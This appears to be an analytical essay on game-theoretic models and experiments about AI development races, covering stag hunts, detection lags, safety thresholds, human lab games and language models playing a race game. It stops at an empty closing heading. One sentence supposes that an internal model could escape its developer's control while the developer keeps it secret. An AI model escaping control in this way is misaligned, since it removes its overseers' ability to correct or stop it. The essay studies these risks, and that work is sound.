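In their example, two people want to meet somewhere along a street, at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet. In AI terms, two sides, A and B, each choose a pace from 0 to 1 and want to match each other. Both would like the shared pace to be 0 when the danger is high and 1 when it is low. A always knows whether the danger is high or low, and B gets it wrong 10% of the time.

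Suppose B follows the ideal rule as well as it can. When the danger is high, A expects B to choose 0 with 90% probability and 1 with 10%, so A's best match is 0.1. When the danger is low, A's best match is 0.9. B can't be sure what A has seen either, so its best reply is to choose 0.18 and 0.82 instead of 0 and 1. Each further round of reasoning moves the two paces closer together, until both sides choose the same pace whatever the danger. If they could choose only 0 or 1, both sides would keep to the ideal rule, because a 10% chance of a mismatch isn't enough to make either switch.

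Real governments have their own reasons to be more careful when the danger is greater, so their pace would probably respond to it somewhat. But the example shows why a crude line can work better than a flexible one. With only two options, each side can tolerate some doubt about what the other has seen. On a sliding scale, each small doubt leads one side to adjust slightly, and the other side then adjusts in response.

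### Public statements and private assurances

A private assurance can work between two rivals. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States secretly told the Soviet Union that it would remove its missiles from Turkey, and secrecy made the offer easier for Kennedy to make. An AI race has more participants, and a company's small doubts about each of the others can add up to a reason to race, as in the earlier example of four competitors. If a company warned its competitors privately, each competitor would also wonder what the company had told the others.

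The main advantage of a summit over a series of private calls is that everyone hears the same statement at the same time and can see that the others have heard it. A meeting of only some of the parties may not provide this advantage. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that the problem in the electronic mail game can persist when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. If American and Chinese officials meet, and American officials then meet European ones, the three groups have not all seen one another receive the same news. Separate accounts of a single meeting can also renew doubt, since each government may wonder which account the other takes seriously.

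A public statement can make only what it contains common knowledge. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. From then on, each knew that the others had publicly acknowledged the danger, but the sentence contained no promise to slow down. An open letter two months earlier had named a line, asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Everybody in the industry knew about it, and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Each could see what the letter asked for without having any reason to expect the others to do it. (Whether words alone can ever supply that reason is a question about cheap talk.)

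### The phrase "AI race" as a signal

Racing can be a focal point too. The phrase "AI race" is short and familiar, and each government knows that the other has heard it. It also implies a course of action, which is to go faster. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a narrative in Washington in which the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so maximum acceleration is the only rational choice. An article in Lawfare objects that a race has a finish line and AI competition has none, but the metaphor can coordinate expectations even if it is inaccurate.

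Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the narrative of an AI race is a source of risk, as is an actual race. The narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the narrative is wrong about China. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found no sign of a Chinese crash programme for AGI and said the government mainly aimed to spread AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), based largely on a paper he co-wrote, traces how American companies have used the narrative since 2017 to argue against regulation and for government contracts. It quotes him calling a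 race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that the fiction could become self-fulfilling.

In a stag hunt, an official American document that declares a race could convince Beijing that the chance of America racing is above the critical probability, where racing becomes Beijing's better choice too. Beijing would then race, and its response would appear to confirm the declaration. Transformer reports something like the first step. The US AI Action Plan, whose opening line declares a race for global dominance, came out during a 2025 conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese participant said it made life very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that such declarations can weaken the people whose influence would make restraint more likely.

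Chinese officials might also discount the phrase if they think American companies talk about a race mainly to win contracts and avoid regulation. They would then learn little from it about what Washington will do. But unless American officials knew that Beijing discounted the phrase, they would still expect China to be frightened and might speed up in advance. A lobbying slogan could therefore do harm even if neither government quite believed it, as long as each thought the other did.

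Ó hÉigeartaigh's case has some tension in it, because if China still wasn't racing towards AGI after eight years of such talk, the talk had been slow to cause the race it predicted. Chinese developers had fewer advanced chips and less capital, so racing to build the largest models was unattractive to them whatever they expected America to do. The phrase should matter more once a rival has the resources to race, though it should matter little if the game is really a prisoner's dilemma.

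## Races over time: slow detection and doubts about the rival

Restraint ought to be easier when rivals can watch each other and change pace than in a stag hunt played only once. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather slow down find it so hard. The models in this paper and their later one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each have two firms, though they think both models may also apply to the United States and China.

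### When each side sees the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. In the example below, a disaster becomes more likely as the frontier (the more advanced firm's technology) advances. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and both keep earning from what they have built.

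Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 5%. If that month also brings a 3% chance of disaster, the firm should continue even if its rival has stopped. If the chance is 8%, the firm should stop as soon as its rival does. But it may not want to stop alone, because the rival's progress would still risk disaster and would reduce the firm's profits.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival's technology would advance no further.

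Their main example is a contest for market share. The prize grows at rate *b* with a firm's own technology, and *γ* (gamma) measures how strongly a lead shifts market share. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, is *λ*₀*e*^(*κt*) when the frontier is at *t*. For two level firms, a small advance raises profits at the rate *b* + *γ*/2, and the ceiling is where the hazard catches up with that rate:

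ceiling = (1/*κ*) × ln((*b* + *γ*/2) / *λ*₀).

With *b* = 0.3, *γ* = 1, *λ*₀ = 0.2 and *κ* = 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5 × ln 4, or 3.47, and the floor is about 1.91. Both are further than the firms would go under a binding agreement. Advancing together leaves market shares unchanged, so the firms would gain only from the growth of the prize, and they would stop once the hazard reached 0.3.

| Stopping point | Level of technology | Chance of disaster on the way there |
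|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

The game changes as the technology advances. Up to a level of 1.01, both firms gain if both continue, which is deadlock. From 1.01 to 3.47, both would be better off if both stopped, but each gains by continuing if the other stops, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The race becomes a stag hunt only beyond 3.47.

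With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too. The race equilibrium of the simple stag hunt disappears when stopping is final and instantly visible. But by the time the firms reach the ceiling, they have run a 78% risk of disaster, so good observation alone doesn't make this race safe.

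### Why slow news can keep a race going

A company that stops training larger models may look much the same from outside for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag, so that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news having arrived yet.

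They illustrate the effect with two firms that are already past the ceiling, so each would like to stop if the other did. A firm's progress raises its profits at rate *α* = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β* = 0.25. The hazard is constant at *λ* = 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster ends it. The firms discount future profits at rate *r* = 0.1. Payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time.

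| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| Stop alone while the rival races until disaster | 0.74 |

If each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, then stopping first is a gamble on the news arriving before disaster does. With an average lag of 2, the gamble is worth 3.24, which is better than racing on. If the lag is long enough, it is worth less than 1.18. Neither firm then stops, so there is never any news to hear, and the endless race sustains itself. This happens when the average lag is longer than

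(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*),

which is 15 in this example. (The firms might still stop together if both expected to.)

A lag of 15 is 15 times the average time to disaster. A firm will still stop with only a 6% chance that its rival finds out in time, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Less patient firms facing less danger tolerate much less delay. If the discount rate is 1 and the hazard is 0.6, stopping together is worth 1 and racing is worth 0.74. An average lag above 0.7 then makes the endless race self-enforcing, even though disaster takes 1.7 units of time on average. The formula also implies that a more dangerous technology makes stopping easier, because a race that will soon end in disaster is worth little.

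When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, they no longer race forever, but they still delay stopping. With an average lag of 2 in the original example, a firm that stops first gets 3.24, while one that keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped gets 5.45. Each firm would like the other to stop first, though both lose by waiting. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and it resembles chicken more than a stag hunt.

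Faster detection shortens the wait. Cutting the average lag from 2 to 0.1 shrinks the advantage of stopping second from 2.2 to 0.6, while the loss from another moment of joint racing stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the frontier overshoots the ceiling by an expected distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

### When the rival may never stop

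So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop racing if it heard the right news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a committed racer (a "crazy type"). In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear of such racers spread from one government to the next, each more reluctant to race than the last. Here a rival is either a committed racer or an ordinary firm with the payoffs above, and the difficulty for each firm is finding out which it faces before disaster strikes.

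Two ordinary firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at a date that each expects the other to choose, such as immediately, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If they plan to stop together, each is tempted to race on until it has proof that the other really stopped. Let *ℓ* be the odds that the rival is an ordinary firm, *W* the value of waiting for proof from an ordinary firm that has just stopped, and *S* the value of stopping first against an ordinary firm that follows once it hears. Stopping together beats waiting for proof when

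*ℓ* × (10 − *W*) ≥ 1.18 − 0.74,

and stopping first beats racing forever when

*ℓ* × (*S* − 1.18) ≥ 1.18 − 0.74.

The right-hand side is what a firm loses by stopping if its rival turns out to be a committed racer. With an average lag of 2, *W* is 5.45 and *S* is 3.24, so the odds must be at least 0.096 for the first condition and 0.21 for the second. As probabilities these are about 9% and 17%, and they divide trust into three regions:

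- Low trust is a chance below 9% that the rival is an ordinary firm. Every equilibrium is then an endless race, even if both firms are in fact ordinary.
- Intermediate trust runs from 9% to 17%. Ordinary firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on which they expect.
- High trust is anything above 17%. Two ordinary firms might still race forever, but the chance of this is at most (0.21/*ℓ*)². If each thinks the other equally likely to be ordinary or a committed racer, *ℓ* is 1 and the chance is at most 4.4%.

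Faster detection raises both *W* and *S*. It makes stopping first less risky, but it also makes waiting for proof more attractive. The next table gives the expected payoffs when each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is ordinary. Racing forever against a rival that also never stops has a payoff of 1.18 at every lag.

| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Possible outcomes |
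|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | Stopping together or an endless race |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Endless race only |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | One firm may stop first and the other follow |

At a lag of 4, proof takes so long to arrive that a firm would rather stop on the agreed date. At a lag of 1, a firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement to stop together collapses, but stopping first is still too risky. The agreement fails once the average lag falls below 2.3, and a firm will stop first only once the lag falls below 0.56. Just below 0.56, the guarantee against an endless race between ordinary firms is still weak because their odds are barely above the threshold.

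In this example, faster detection does harm only if trust is between about 7% and 12%, which seems too low to matter for most rivals. But the range depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. For the less patient firms, which value stopping together at 1 and racing at 0.74, the range is about 73% to 86%. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to be ordinary, they can stop together when the average lag is above 1.1, can only race when it is between 0.45 and 1.1, and can rely on one of them to stop first when it is below 0.45. Two rivals who trust each other fairly well could therefore be worse off with somewhat faster detection.

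### When the pace can change

Few AI companies would stop developing for good, and none would need to if safety work could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold and positive above it. Restraint here means keeping level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

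The hazard may grow as a race leaves safety further behind. To reduce it to one number, they define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold equally valuable. If *R* is the value of that race per unit of current profit, then

effective hazard = 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

As before, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Their Theorem 1 covers strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the safety threshold now stand:

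- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and a race at full speed is not.

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of keeping to the safe pace. This equals the gain from the firm's own progress minus the harm from its rival's. The upper cut-off is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because the harm from the rival's progress is not subtracted, since the firm suffers that harm whether or not it slows down. Between the two cut-offs, the danger is great enough that both firms would do better if both kept to the safe pace, but not great enough to justify a firm slowing down while its rival races.

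With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. With *r* = 3, two level firms at the safety threshold get 0.4 from lasting restraint and 0.345 from a race. Now suppose a firm at the threshold is 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the safe pace, its rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff depends on what happens after the rival catches up.

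| Effective hazard | Leader races on | Leader slows, but both race after the rival catches up | Leader slows, and both keep the safe pace after the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.9, a leader that expects its rival to keep racing gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing on, so it races. Slowing down would bring a short period of safety but lose it the lead. The same slowdown is worth 0.370 if the rival will also slow down after catching up. At 1.2, the short period of safety outweighs the lost lead, so the leader slows down whatever it expects the rival to do.

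A large lead makes slowing down less attractive to the leader. At a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather keep racing even if it were certain its rival would eventually keep to the safe pace too. Roussel and colleagues found the opposite for a state far enough ahead. The results differ because slowing down in this model lets the rival catch up. An agreement that froze the gap would suit the leader better, but the laggard would have less reason to sign it.

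Faster progress on safety lowers both cut-offs because the safe pace is closer to full speed, so firms give up less by keeping to it. If *g* rises from ½ to ¾, the cut-offs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 becomes high enough to rule out the race at full speed. Safety research can therefore change which game the firms are in, as well as make each step of development less dangerous.

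### The threat of renewed racing

The racing equilibrium can help sustain restraint. Suppose both firms, like Skyrms's conditional cooperators, keep to the safe pace until either departs from it, and then race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A firm that breaks away gets 0.345 from the race instead of 0.4 from restraint, so it has no reason to break away. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, firms that start level at the safety threshold can sustain restraint whenever each prefers lasting restraint to a lasting race. The threat to race is credible in that range because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

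The threat depends on each side seeing its rival's pace accurately. A single misreading, like those that start the spirals in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, would set off a permanent race. Real rivals would want a milder response, such as matching a burst of speed for a while and then slowing down.

Rivals also can't punish what they can't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms whose new capabilities become visible, earn profits and create danger only when deployed, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. With a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

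0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*).

The payoff from cheating reaches the 0.4 from restraint when *L* is about 0.61. With longer lags, each firm gains by cheating, so restraint can't last even though both prefer it, and the stag hunt in effect becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Time is in arbitrary units, so 0.61 doesn't correspond to any number of months. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09, but at effective hazards of 1 or more, restraint can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only moderately above the lower cut-off.

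This lag makes a firm slow to see that its rival has sped up, whereas the lag in *Racing to Ruin* makes it slow to see that its rival has stopped. In these models, detecting a rival's acceleration sooner can only help restraint, but detecting a stop sooner can hurt it by encouraging the other firm to wait for proof. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work on site, though inspection also takes time.

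The assumption that a model is dangerous only after deployment is convenient but doubtful. An internal model could speed up its developer's research before outsiders knew it existed, so the hidden lead could grow faster than the formula predicts. But the model could also escape the developer's control during that time, so a firm would run some of the risk while still cheating in secret.

### Testing the assumptions

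More than two firms compete at the frontier of AI. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms if they all see every stop at once, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will follow. Fudenberg and Koh don't extend their results on lags and trust in the same way. Those results would probably be less favourable with more firms, since one committed racer is enough for the danger to continue.

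*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories directly. Each chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main example, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three together, this period would lengthen to 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence for the model.

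Gan finds that if one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Adding more laboratories also makes each one race harder, as long as their number doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful model, in which competitors should respond to a credible commitment to slower development by slowing down too. Restraint can spread in both models, but how far it spreads remains an open question. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of speeding up again later sustains restraint, but Gan's laboratories can't make that threat.

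The grim trigger can still work if some firms gain more from progress than others, but only if every firm does better under restraint than in a race. Suppose *α* is 2 for one firm and 3 for the other, and the hazard is 0.9. The second firm gets 0.50 from lasting restraint and 0.53 from a lasting race, so the first firm's threat to race won't keep it to the safe pace.

Both models also assume that the firms know how the hazard depends on their progress. In the market-share example, a firm that thought the hazard was half as great would not stop at 3.47 even if its rival did. It would continue alone to about 4.4, and a rival that foresaw this could no longer count on ending the danger by stopping. Seeing a rival's decisions is therefore of limited use if the firms disagree about when to stop.

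Firms in these models care only about profits, and a disaster ends all profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also took account of the harm to society. But if a disaster left a firm with half its profits, the firm would give the hazard only half as much weight, and the ceiling in the market-share example would rise from 3.47 to 5.20. Also, not everyone considers disaster much worse than losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model so that a firm can regard a rival's victory as, say, 40% as bad as disaster. A government that put the figure near 100% would see little point in stopping first, because it would fear the rival's lead almost as much as a disaster.

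The ceiling is most sensitive to the assumption that danger ends when development does. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having one in use, and *Racing to Ruin* includes only the first in its main model. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. Stopping then only prevents the danger from getting worse, so a level firm compares the growth in its profits with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the market-share example that fraction never exceeds 0.4, while profits grow at 0.8, so their formula no longer gives a ceiling. Firms with dangerous systems already in use may therefore need a way to make those systems safe before an agreement to stop developing is worth much to them.

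## What people do in laboratory stag hunts and AI race games

In theory, a stag hunt can end in a race or in restraint, and models differ on which factors determine the outcome. Since the 1980s, economists have paid volunteers, mostly students, to play such games. More recently, researchers have run a version about AI development, first with people and then with language models.

### Why large groups slide to the worst outcome

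People can fail to reach the outcome they all prefer even when nobody gains from anyone else's loss. The classic evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They divided 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16 and asked each student to pick a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. Each player then earned, in dollars,

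0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

If everyone picks 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everyone picks 1, each earns $0.70. Everyone picking the same number is an equilibrium for any number from 1 to 7. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only $0.10. After each round, the players learned only the lowest number picked.

In the first round 31% of the students picked 7, but no group's lowest number was above 4. The cautious players' low numbers cost the others money, so the others lowered theirs. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were picking 1.

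Pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7 when the same two people played the same game repeatedly. Pairs whose members changed partners every round didn't settle on any number. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) argues that players were unsure what the others would do and adapted to what they saw, a pattern that the traditional theories for choosing between equilibria don't explain.

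These results are more encouraging for two governments than for half a dozen AI companies, because one firm that cuts its safety testing short can set the safety level for all of them. But cooperation is also easier in this game than in an AI race. A player who picks 1 earns the same whatever the others pick, so nobody has a reason to mislead anyone. In the first stag hunt table, a side that races does better if its rival holds back, so it wants its rival to trust it.

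### Do small errors in information decide the outcome?

According to the global-game model, players who each see the payoffs with a small private error should all switch between the safe and risky choices at one predictable cut-off, while exact public information can bring back both equilibria. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Players in groups of 15 chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everybody saw the exact value of the risky payment, and in others each player saw it with a private error.

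Players used cut-offs in both kinds of session, and the cut-offs were equally predictable, so public information didn't produce the unpredictability that the theory allows for. It did make players somewhat more willing to take the risk that made everyone better off. If governments behave similarly, a respected public assessment of AI danger would make restraint a little more likely without making their behaviour less predictable.

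Players also seem to need practice before they behave as the theory predicts. Khan's (2017) review of earlier experiments, in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, describes a test by Cabrales and co-authors (2007) in which behaviour in the basic game reached the predicted equilibrium after 50 rounds. Rivals deciding whether to start a crash programme won't have 50 rounds. The riskiness of cooperating does seem to affect players reliably. Khan also reviews a study by Schmidt and co-authors (2003), in which people's choices changed significantly with changes in risk dominance but not with changes in how much better the good equilibrium was. This fits the earlier result that a worse mutual race doesn't by itself make holding back any safer.

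### What happens when the players can talk

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let either one or both players send nonbinding messages. In a game where one choice was less risky, as hunting hare is, two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, but one-way messages did not. In another coordination game, which included a cooperative option, one-way messages helped, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. Two-way messages worked better in the first game, possibly because a player who only sends a message still doesn't know whether the other believes it.

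Other results are less favourable. According to Khan, Clark and co-authors (2001) found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate no matter what he himself planned to do. Both sides in the AI stag hunt have this preference.

Khan also tested the arms-race model of Baliga and Sjöström directly, with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, against an anonymous partner, choosing between two options labelled X and Y. X stood for building weapons, or racing. The loss from holding back alone (*d*) was 11 and the advantage of racing alone (*μ*) was 5. A computer gave each player a private cost of racing:

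- 3, with a probability of 10%. These players were committed racers.
- 5.1, with a probability of 40%.
- 9 in half the sessions and 8 in the other half, with a probability of 50%.

An equilibrium in which those players hold back exists when the top cost is 9, but Khan expected fear to spread to everybody when it is 8. Half the players in each version could chat freely for a limited time before choosing.

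| | Top cost 9 | Top cost 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No talk: players who raced | 22 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Free chat: players who raced | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Without talk, the difference between 22 and 26 is small enough to be chance. Khan suggests that people may not follow the long chain of reasoning that the model requires, and 14 of the 40 players who should have raced did hold back. The design was also a weak test, because a player with a cost of 8 who expects only the two lower-cost types to race loses 5.5 on average whether they race or hold back. Holding back was still reasonable, so the experiment can't show whether fear would have spread if the incentive to race had been stronger.

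Talk had a much clearer effect. When players could talk, the number of racers fell by more than 85% in both versions, to about four, which is how many committed racers to expect among 40 people if each has a 10% chance of being one. Players who expected their partner to race were more likely to race, as they should be in a stag hunt. The drop in racing supports the model's conclusion about talk more than its explanation, because Khan's players could write whatever they liked, while the model allows only two fixed messages. In a second set of experiments, Khan had a third party recommend a choice. Play became more aggressive after some of the recommendations, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

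People are also fairly honest about themselves. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that about 80% truthfully revealed their private type before playing the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Lying is less tempting in this game than in an AI race.

Talk also helped in a game where power shifts from one player to the other, as it might when an AI lead grows. In Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), a rising power made an offer to a declining one, which could accept it or fight before its chances of winning got worse. Preventive wars were less likely when the players could communicate, when they dealt with each other repeatedly, when the shift in power was smaller, and when the rising power could commit itself in advance.

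### An AI race played for money

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported a direct test of racing behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

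The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20% chance of losing everything.

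If players could only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the maximum risk would determine which game they were playing. The payoffs below, in points, are calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas for a race of average length. The last column gives the share of people's actual choices that were Unsafe from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game | Critical probability | Unsafe choices |
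|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None (always race) | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 32% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 97% | 56% |

All-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria of this restricted game when the maximum risk is between about 0.515 and 0.921. Between about 0.13 and 0.515, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

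Raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, even though it raises the critical probability from 32% to 97% and so should have made players far more tolerant of suspicion. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance and added the 10% version later. People who had chosen riskier gambles beforehand took no more risks in the race than others did.

The stag hunt in the table is a useful simplification, but players in the experiment had more than two strategies, which may explain part of the puzzle. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step. Over nine rounds with a maximum setback risk of 90%, this strategy carries only a 10% risk and is worth about 99 points instead of 59. Being safe throughout is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can also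 use strategies that copy the rival's last move.

Players' choices depended more on their rival's last move than on the risk level. In a statistical model that accounts for each player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. That looks like the defensive matching expected in a stag hunt, though people also copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Part of the effect may also arise because both players in some pairs are bolder throughout. In the analysis planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the comparable effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

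The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In the fullest model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level, but only if both had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory. The experiment is weak evidence that fear of falling behind causes racing, although that explanation is plausible.

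The setback is also unlike an AI catastrophe because it affects only the winner. A player who falls behind is safe from it, and an unsafe winner never harms a cautious rival. The experiment therefore shows how people trade speed against a risk to themselves, but not how they would treat a shared risk.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) how seven language models played the same two-player race. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds.

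| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and Claude Opus 5 differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of choices and found eleven common patterns, with about 13% of the sequences fitting none of them. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the best choices under the payoff table than anything the humans did. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe choices stayed between 12% and 15% across risk levels.

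Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

A sensible-looking move doesn't show that a model has followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the same game was presented with a different story. Researchers who want to know how governments would behave can't use such models as substitutes for people. A government that asked one for advice about a race might get an answer that depended mostly on the wording of the question.

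### Experts in a simulated race

Older evidence comes from people who know much more about AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective covering 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. At least 39 sessions included someone who worked in, or was training for, AI development or governance.

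When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and some signed agreements to slow down while continuing in secret. Governments that negotiated near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to find terms that suited both. Outcomes were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

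Of all the evidence, this game comes closest to the real situation, but it is also the least controlled. Three facilitators, who had also designed the game, drew the lessons from their own experience. They decided during play whether the teams' actions succeeded, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules also encouraged racing by giving teams victory conditions and a sequence of technologies to develop. But many players came from groups already worried about AI, so one might have expected them to hold back.

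### From volunteers to governments

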